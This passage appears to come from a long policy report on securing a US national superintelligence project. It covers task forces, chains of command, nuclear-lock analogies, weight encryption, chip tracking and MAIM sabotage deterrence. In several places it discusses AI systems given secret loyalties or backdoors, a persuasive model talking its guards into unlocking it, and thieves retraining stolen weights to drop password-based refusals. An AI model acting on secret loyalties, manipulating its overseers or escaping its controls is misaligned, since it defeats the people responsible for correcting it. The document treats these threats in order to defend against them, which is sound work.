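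The mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, and the order does not direct anyone to build superintelligence. The platform has to meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, which is far from a commitment to SL5. An executive order also cannot provide new money, which only Congress can do.

On 19 September 2026 Trump said he was forming an "AI Force", and compared it to the Space Force, the military branch Congress created by law in 2019. The White House did not immediately clarify whether the AI Force would be military or civilian, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form ‘AI Force’* (2026). Graham (2026) found few details about its mission or authority in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* Congress would have to pass another law to create a new armed service.

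In October Trump announced a civilian task force instead, the Super Intelligence Force. Its name is misleading because an order he signed on 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that the new term keeps the old one's legal definition for now. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new definition to Congress. Until the law changes, a rule about "super intelligence" could apply to an ordinary chatbot, so anyone judging a proposal should check which meaning it uses.

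The task force's four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's position could give the group good access to counterintelligence. The energy secretary is not one of the four leaders, although the Genesis Mission belongs to the Energy Department.

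Trump told the task force to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. International Business Times UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) reported that the task force would also examine security risks and possible legislation, but that its powers were unclear. A presidential announcement cannot give the task force powers that Congress has not granted, so it has to rely on the powers its members' agencies already have.

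The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the June order ruled out licensing, so the government cannot revoke a company's licence for protecting its weights badly.

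In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) warns that no major AI company can stop a sophisticated state from stealing its leading models, and that adversaries can probably plant hidden behaviour in them. Mahmood opposes heavy regulation and writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, but he wants the government to secure the whole AI supply chain. How well a company protects its weights still depends largely on how much it chooses to spend.

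### How China directs its laboratories

China has not merged its leading developers either, but its government has more control over them. SCSP identifies two state-backed institutes that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Many of the country's best-known models come from competing companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Harris and Harris judge that the Chinese government could concentrate chips and industry behind a single project more easily than the American government.

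China also limits where some researchers can travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These press reports cover particular people and companies, so they do not show how widely such limits apply now.

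Travel limits make it harder for foreign spies to approach researchers and for foreign companies to hire them. They also keep researchers from conferences where they might learn something useful. An American project could write similar limits into the contracts of the few hundred people with access to its most valuable secrets. Applying them to a whole industry would be much harder legally and would drive away people the project needs.

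State direction may also help China use what it steals. Officials can give a stolen method to whichever company is best able to develop it, or to several at once. American officials who obtained a Chinese method would have to justify giving it to one private company and not to its competitors. A merged project would avoid that problem, and a partnership could do so by agreeing in advance who receives such information.

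### When the government distrusts the maker

A government that relies on a company's model also has to trust the company. In 2026 the Pentagon decided it did not trust Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A military customer has reason to object, because it does not want a supplier deciding in wartime which missions its equipment may perform.

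On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, had found that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the decision still stood in mid-November.

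The two findings are compatible, because a maker's influence over its model can be a real danger even when a government uses it as a pretext to punish a critic.

The appeals court's concern is technically sound, since the experiments with planted loyalties show how much power fine-tuning gives to whoever controls it. But Anthropic stated its conditions openly, while a backdoor works only if the owner does not know about it. The same concern applies to every company that trains a model for the government. Merging the laboratories would not resolve the concern, because the influence would pass to the officials and researchers who ran the merged project.

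In a partnership, the government and the developer should agree on the permitted uses before training begins, while either can still withdraw. The government should keep its own signed copy of the model on machines it controls, and refuse any update that its auditors have not approved. The developer could then no longer change the model after delivery, though it would still have shaped the model during training. A second developer would protect the government if the first withdrew or proved untrustworthy.

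The government should also not punish companies for stating their conditions. A company that expects retaliation may hide its objections until the state depends on its model, or stay out of the project. Only a few developers can build the most advanced models, so losing even one would set the project back.

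## Controlling who gives the orders, and disabling stolen copies

Whoever owns the project, a few people will have the authority to give its system orders. A rival that gains leverage over those people can use the system without stealing or altering the weights. The chain of command has to prevent this and still work quickly in an emergency. It can't control a stolen copy, so the project needs separate safeguards against theft.

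### How a rival could obtain a valid order

The rival could recruit or coerce an insider. From the late 1960s until 1985, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, and the people he recruited sold the Soviet Union the keys to the navy's encrypted messages. China pressures researchers through their relatives, and the same method would work just as well on an official who approves orders.

An honest official might give the order after seeing faked evidence that an attack was coming. The order would be genuine, so no check on the official's identity would catch it.

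Impersonation has become much easier. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret payment and suspected it was fraudulent. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes. The call convinced the employee, who transferred about $25 million.

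Secrecy helps the rival by keeping the inner group small, and automated research could shrink it further. One researcher told Harris and Harris that OpenAI's innermost circle might eventually be a single executive. A small group gives the rival fewer people to study. An official who receives a strange order may have nobody to ask about it, because their colleagues are not cleared to know.

The table shows how the approval rule changes the risk, assuming for illustration that a rival has an independent 5% chance of gaining control of each official.

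| Who must approve an order | Chance the rival can issue one | Chance the rival can block one |
|---|---|---|
| The only official | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two officials | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Any two of ten | 8.6% | Almost none |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Letting any two of ten officials give an order is riskier than trusting one person, because the rival needs to compromise only the two weakest. A small group is therefore safe enough if several of its members must approve each order. Secrecy becomes dangerous when it leaves one or two people able to act without anyone else's agreement.

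Requiring three of five officials to approve an order looks best, but only if the officials are independent. If one leader appoints all five, or all five read the same false intelligence report, the risk could be close to that of relying on a single official. Different institutions should appoint them, and at least one should have a separate source of intelligence.

### Seizure by insiders

A rival could also help someone inside the project who wants power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse.

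Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. People running an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Or a few officials could keep the best AI abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning to themselves, and use them to gather power until they could seize the rest of it.

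The plotters in these scenarios are mainly heads of state, military leaders and executives, but a foreign state could work through any of them. It could supply money or damaging information about their opponents, then threaten to reveal its help once they were in power. A plotter also has to weaken the audits and approvals that keep foreign agents out, so a rival could benefit from a coup it had no part in.

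Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against such misuse, audit for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. A project can let other agencies and congressional staff use the model over a slow connection without giving them copies that could be stolen.

### How the United States locks its nuclear weapons

American nuclear forces follow what insiders call the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Certification involves a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the person's record and an interview, and officials periodically reassess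 those they certify.

A Department of Defense directive also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from these two-person teams. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's controls, so the rule keeps people who know the weaknesses out of positions where they could exploit them.

Missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their weapons without a code sent to them in a message after the president has authorised an attack. They also check an authentication code to make sure the message does not come from an impostor.

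A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps the arming circuits disconnected until someone enters the right code. Early versions used four digits, which allow 10,000 combinations. Trying one every five seconds would exhaust them in 14 hours, so designers made later weapons disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. A declassified list in the online archive The President and the Bomb describes a later lock that accepted any of six six-digit codes, which gives a random guess about a one in 167,000 chance. The newest publicly known type uses 12 digits.

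A thief might try to bypass the lock, so designers buried it inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. Some weapons also destroy their own essential parts when they detect tampering, and some have a control that lets their guards disable them.

Concern about American nuclear weapons in allied countries led to the first locks on them. Around 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases and saw aircraft on the runway carrying American nuclear bombs, with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

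President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands, in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
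- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner warned that the available locks could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that the locks had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. The Pentagon wanted to place weapons near the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them, and Congress worried about allies. Bellovin is probably right about what mattered most, but Wiesner's list includes American forces, and in a later talk Bellovin himself counted "rogue (or pressured)" American troops among the threats.

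Wiesner expected the whole programme to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964. The government gave it the highest national priority in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). But it postponed a decision on Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no PALs. Installing the rest took two more years.

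A working lock gives little protection if everyone it is meant to stop knows the code. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that before 1977 crews had to set their unlocking panel to eight zeros before firing, and that they all knew the code. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Bellovin points out that the dispute concerns the missile's launch controls, which are separate from the PAL inside a warhead.

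The two accounts conflict, but Blair's is believable because commanders feared that a missing code would stop them from firing in a war. A project in a close race could make the same mistake by keeping all its approval keys in one place. The Air Force now changes the Minuteman codes every year, which requires visiting the launch sites and can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

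These controls restrain everyone except the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A project that copied them exactly would have no protection if a foreign state blackmailed the president.

### Why a model is harder to lock

Harris and Harris point out that the operators of a nuclear weapon decide roughly where to aim it and whether to launch. A model, by contrast, accepts any instruction that someone can put into words. Two officers might approve an order to test the resilience of a foreign power grid without realising that the system would switch the grid off, so they need to approve the targets, tools and effects as well as the wording.

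Researchers will also use the model all day. If 500 of them each make 40 requests a day, and two people each spend two minutes checking every request, the project needs about 167 full-time reviewers. Two-person review is therefore practical only for orders with serious consequences.

Unlike a warhead, a capable model might talk its guards into unlocking it. Harris and Harris suggest that nobody on the project should use a model alone once it is persuasive enough.

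The largest difference is that a PAL is part of the weapon, whereas a model's approval rules are in the software around the weights, which a thief who copies the weights can leave behind. Developers could train a model to refuse orders that lack a password, but the thief could retrain it to obey without one. A limit on wrong guesses would not help, because the thief could start again with a fresh copy. The model therefore has no equivalent of the self-destruction that Wiesner wanted.

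### A command procedure

The procedure below is one way to match the approvals to the consequences. The exact numbers matter less than fixing them before a crisis.

| Order | Who approves | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the isolated network | One authorised researcher | Fixed limits on tools and computing power |
| A change to the model, its standing instructions or its permissions | Two people, one of them an independent auditor | A test on an isolated copy first |
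| Action outside the project, such as entering a foreign network | Three of five senior officials | A written target, scope and expiry time |
| Action that could kill people or cripple a country | The president and three of the five | A 24-hour delay, unless an attack is under way |
| A pause | Any authorised person | One hour, then senior approval to extend it |
| A restart after a suspected breach | Three of the five and an outside inspector | A written account of the cause |

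Nuclear specialists told Harris and Harris that base commanders sometimes hold delegated authority to launch, with additional checks. The brothers expect a superintelligence project to need narrow exceptions too, for decisions that cannot wait. These could safely start with defensive action on the project's own computers, such as disconnecting a network that an intruder has entered. An exception for attacking foreign computers would give a rival a reason to fake an emergency.

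Each official should carry a small device that proves their identity using a secret key that never leaves it. The device shows the full order on its own screen, because a hacked computer could display one order and submit another. It then signs the order, including its text, limits, expiry time and serial number. The machines running the model reject an order if anyone has changed a word of it. They also reject any serial number they have already received, so a rival can't resend an old order.

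A signature proves which device approved an order, but not that the device's owner was willing. Each official should have a second PIN that appears to work normally but holds the order and silently alerts the security team. The 24-hour delay makes this more convincing, since a kidnapper would not expect an immediate result. Still, an official whose child is a hostage may be too frightened to use the second PIN.

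The officials should be in different buildings when they approve orders, so that one group of kidnappers cannot hold them all. Someone should also call each of them back on a number already on file, a step that would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. Regular private interviews and unannounced drills with false orders would test whether people refuse when they should.

For every order, the project should log the full instructions, the model version, the approvers, the answers and any actions the model took. Each entry should include a hash of the previous one, so that deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. A complete log would be valuable to spies, like the wiretap records that Salt Typhoon copied, so the full text should stay on site. An outside inspector can hold the hashes, which reveal nothing about the orders, and use them later to check that nobody has rewritten the log.

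Harris and Harris give three reasons to halt development: evidence of a serious security breach, evidence that people cannot control the system, and signs that oversight is failing. Technical staff will usually see the evidence first. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling an emergency channel on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

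Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a channel for dissent that ends in a decision, with a representative to argue on behalf of staff who want to stay anonymous. This would matter most when the suspicious orders come from the project's leader.

Inspectors from outside the project need legal authority that its leader cannot withdraw. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. American law offers a precedent for keeping an outside group small, since it lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders from both parties. Eight politicians could not inspect a superintelligence by themselves, so they would need specialists with security clearances who could enter the site, read the log and question researchers.

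### Making a stolen copy useless

The nearest equivalent to a PAL for a model is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. Each chip contains its own secret key, which it uses to prove to a server that it is genuine and running approved software, a process called attestation. The server then sends the chip the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected part of its memory. Someone who steals only the encrypted file cannot use it.

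Companies can already buy much of this technology. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs offer a protected mode, called confidential computing, that supports attestation. But it was not designed to withstand a state's best engineers if they have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors. They could also use the keys to defeat Nvidia's protections. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the project would still need guards and locked rooms.

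The protection also ends once anyone obtains an unencrypted copy. An intruder might take one from a chip's memory while the model is running, or find one that a researcher saved for convenience. The thief can then run the model on any suitable chips, including Chinese ones. Encryption tied to hardware is worth having because it makes backups and files in transit much safer, but the machines that run the model remain the main target.

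A location check sets a limit on how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than light travels in half the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 25 milliseconds. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without moving its secret key closer to the server.

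Such checks could reveal that someone has smuggled chips into China. They would not stop those chips from running a stolen model, and they do not cover the chips that China makes itself. They help a national project indirectly, because a thief with fewer good chips gets less out of a stolen copy.

Remote shutdown could stop smuggled chips. A simple shutdown command fails if the thief disconnects the chip from the internet. An expiring licence is stronger because the chip stops after, say, a week unless it receives a newly signed permission, even if it is disconnected. But an attacker who disables the licence server for more than a week can stop the legitimate owner's chips too.

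Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that robust on-chip security for enforcing international agreements did not yet exist and would normally take years to develop. There is still no public sign that a leading developer could make a stolen, unencrypted model stop working on a rival's chips. A project should treat these measures as ways to delay a thief, and should protect the weights as carefully as it would without them.

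### What Congress is about to require

The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to reduce chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. American Compass had listed the Chip Security Act as one of the three in the Senate's version. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details could still change.

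The Act would not create a shutdown switch. The committee's version includes a clause to keep the security mechanisms from affecting how advanced chips function, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). The Act may not lead to electronic tracking either, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed inspections of the buyer's site or certifications from an American company as alternatives to timed signals.

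Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version of the Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman is not a lawyer, but both criticisms follow from the wording. The requirements would apply to exported chips, so the Act would not help secure the chips at a project's own site in the United States.

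The industry has given inconsistent accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsored the bill and has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible, because timing a signed reply needs no new science. The harder engineering problem is protecting the key from someone who owns the chip.

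### The H20 dispute

Whoever controls a shutdown switch can use it against the chips' owner. This became a diplomatic problem in July 2025, just after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

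China published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it did. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that no chip should have one, because a built-in switch would help hackers and hostile states. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. The government abandoned the Clipper chip after researchers found weaknesses in it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to location checks.

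China feared that the American government would use the kill switch as intended, while Nvidia warned that someone else would take it over. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. But the Juniper case, in which an intruder took over a suspected backdoor, supports Nvidia's warning.

The objection is very strong against a universal shutdown switch. If one key could stop all two million GPUs at a project's site, a rival that stole it could disable the site with a single message instead of a missile strike. The objection is weaker against location checks, because a chip that only answers a timed message gives an attacker much less power than one that obeys a command to stop.

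A project should therefore refuse chips that their manufacturer can disable remotely, and should not build a switch into its own chips that could disable them all. If it has to place chips abroad, where a host government might seize them, expiring licences could be worth the risk. It should then divide the chips into groups with separate keys. With 20 equal groups, someone who stole one key could stop only 5% of the chips. Issuing a licence should require the same three-of-five approval as a serious order, and the chips should keep working without a new licence long enough for the project to repair or replace the licence server.

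## Responding to a rival's project with sabotage or deterrence

A project can keep its secrets, its model and its chain of command safe and still lose to a rival that finishes first by its own efforts. A government can respond to that danger by leaving the rival alone and concentrating on defence, secretly disrupting the rival's work to gain time, or threatening to attack any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence.

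All three require spies in the rival's laboratories. Without them, a government that only defends itself may never learn that the rival has stolen its model, and one that issues threats will not know when to carry them out.

### The case for attacking the rival

Harris and Harris argue that a project cannot rely on defence alone. The special forces and intelligence specialists they interviewed said repeatedly that ordinary security would fail unless an offensive counterintelligence team worked alongside it. Counterintelligence means catching and frustrating foreign spies, and offensive counterintelligence attacks the organisations that send them. The specialists also said that nobody knows whether such a team is effective until it has been used against a real adversary.

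The brothers want the United States to go well beyond catching spies by delaying China's progress and securing its own laboratories before it pushes ahead with superintelligence. They want the delay because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control such a system, and faster American research might not gain enough time. The project would use each new AI ability in operations against China as soon as that ability was ready.

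They accept that this could lead to war and that the race could "escalate without limit across all warfighting domains", although they think mutual sabotage is more likely. They argue that the danger exists anyway, because China would respond to any American developer, public or private, that came close to superintelligence. National security professionals also told them that Russia and China already carry out low-level industrial sabotage in the United States.

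The case for acting against spies is good, since American codebreakers found Soviet agents whom years of vetting had missed. The case for sabotaging Chinese laboratories is weaker, because sabotage could worsen a risk that already exists. Many of the people who recommended offensive operations had spent their careers on them, and outsiders can't check whether the operations would work because the public report is redacted.

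Sabotage also gains little time for a project that is easy to steal from. In the earlier invented example, an unprotected project had an 80% chance of having its system stolen. Delaying the rival's own research by three months would add only 0.6 months to that project's expected lead, because a rival that steals the system does not need to finish its own research. If strong security lowered the chance of theft to 30%, the same delay would add 2.1 months. A government that wants to disrupt its rival should therefore secure its own laboratories first.

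The project's managers should not decide whether to attack a rival's project, because they benefit from any delay to their competitor but would not suffer most of the harm from a war. The president and several senior officials should have to approve each attack, as they would any other use of the system that could cripple a country.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

The best-known plan for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think something like MAIM already exists, because leading AI projects are easy to sabotage, and that governments should make it more stable.

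Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to treat an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, whether or not the United States could control the system. An American promise of peaceful use would not help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. China therefore has a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. The United States has little reason to begin if it expects China to succeed in stopping the project. The same reasoning applies with the two countries reversed.

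China could begin by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack the project's computers, and then physically strike its data centres or power supply. Beyond that, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step would be meant to show that China is serious and give the United States a chance to stop.

Several measures are supposed to keep a mistake from starting a war. The two governments would tell each other which activities they considered intolerable and how they might respond. They would put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Later they would allow inspections, partly carried out by AI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to notice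 it and try to stop it.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But MAIM relies on attacking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it with American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do.

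Oscar Delaney of IAPS divides the argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

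Multiplying the three probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM stops the United States from building superintelligence alone. The numbers are one researcher's judgement. They also imply a 42% chance of a damaging Chinese attack, and a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States continues anyway. A project's designer therefore has to plan for the attack whether or not it changes American policy.

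### Seeing the rival's progress

MAIM works only if each government can tell how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.)

Spies can count chips and data centres, but a developer can also advance by finding a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, or in too many laboratories for them to watch. China can spy on American projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American laboratories are less secure and Chinese companies work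 closely with their government.

A spy who can see how close a rival's project is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each government might also spread false information to make its own project look less advanced.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a dangerous project each year. A government's spies detect nine out of ten such projects, but also raise a false alarm in one out of every ten years without a project. Over 1,000 years, they would correctly report 45 projects and wrongly report 95. If the government attacked after every alarm, it would be wrong about two times in three.

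Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments might attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. But a government that has promised to attack will lose credibility if it ignores an alarm, so MAIM could turn some false alarms into attacks. Inspections would help, and they might be easier to negotiate between states that can already hurt each other. MIRI, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this reasoning is circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat but are supposed to use the threat to obtain the inspections.

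### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-documented attempt to hold back a strategic programme by sabotaging its computers is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created. It attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed.

An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), it closed valves in six cascades in a group of 18, each containing 164 centrifuges. It also took over the monitoring system, so the operators could not see what was happening. The attackers could have damaged many centrifuges this way without breaking enough to arouse suspicion.

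The largest known losses came two years later. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, the most until then. By February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them, or 11.5%, out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, but usually not so many at once.

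Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme range from a delay of several years to an acceleration. *Strategic Cyber Effects* cites General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, who thought Stuxnet set the programme back by two to three years. A 2025 account by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ called the effect "devastating" and said Iran had lost 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, a much larger share than the inspectors' count implies.

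Albright and his colleagues were more cautious in February 2011, concluding that Stuxnet had delayed the work at Natanz during 2010 but had not slowed the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*. That stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Cato also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown.

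Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage from Stuxnet inconclusive and thought the attack might even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of her argument, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the attack revealed weaknesses that Iran might not otherwise have found and encouraged it to improve its security.

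The stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not prove that the attack failed. But the physical evidence fits a delay of months better than one of years. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that by October 2011 Iran was producing more enriched uranium each month than a year earlier, although it needed disproportionately more centrifuges to do so. An AI developer with spare chips could likewise compensate for sabotage by using more of them.

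### Whether sabotage would work in time

About two years passed between the first known version of Stuxnet and the largest losses it caused. An AI project might finish much sooner, so a government that wants to be able to stop one at short notice would have to break into its systems during peacetime. If the victim found the intruders, it could not tell whether they were preparing for an emergency or about to attack.

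Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. RTÉ reported that Iranian engineers at first blamed their broken centrifuges on faulty equipment and bad design. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. That may be true of the risk in general, but a rival cannot take an attack as a warning if the attack looks like an equipment failure.

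MIRI doubts that secret attacks could do more than slow a project, because developers monitor training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. In war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side stopped the other. This is weak evidence because war games depend on their designers' assumptions, but it is consistent with what happened at Natanz.

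Missiles and drones could do more damage. But RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat is unconvincing because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites without nuclear weapons.

This objection is much weaker when the target is a national project. A merged project might have only one site secure enough to run its model, and the 2026 attacks in the Gulf disabled several data centres for months. A rival's threat of attack could therefore be believable against a project concentrated in one place, even if it would not work against a scattered industry.

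Even then, a rival would have to keep attacking. If each successful strike stopped work for six months, delaying a project by five years would take ten in a row. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten worked would be about 11%. MAIM could give governments time to negotiate, but it probably could not hold back a determined state for long.

### Where to draw the red line

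A government that threatens to attack has to make clear what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists people.

MIRI objects that such a line comes dangerously late. Once many AI systems were doing all the research, a rival might have very little time left to act. Developers could also approach the line by automating a little more each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. The objection has become stronger since MIRI published it in April 2025, because AI now does much more of the leading laboratories' work. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell a laboratory that had automated 90% of its research from one that had automated all of it.

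Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. For example, American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a laboratory could automate its last few research jobs without outsiders knowing, whereas everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down the power grid.

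MIRI would prefer to set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could check compliance more easily, but states would have to give up some useful AI, which they are more likely to do by agreement than under threat.

### Keeping retaliation limited
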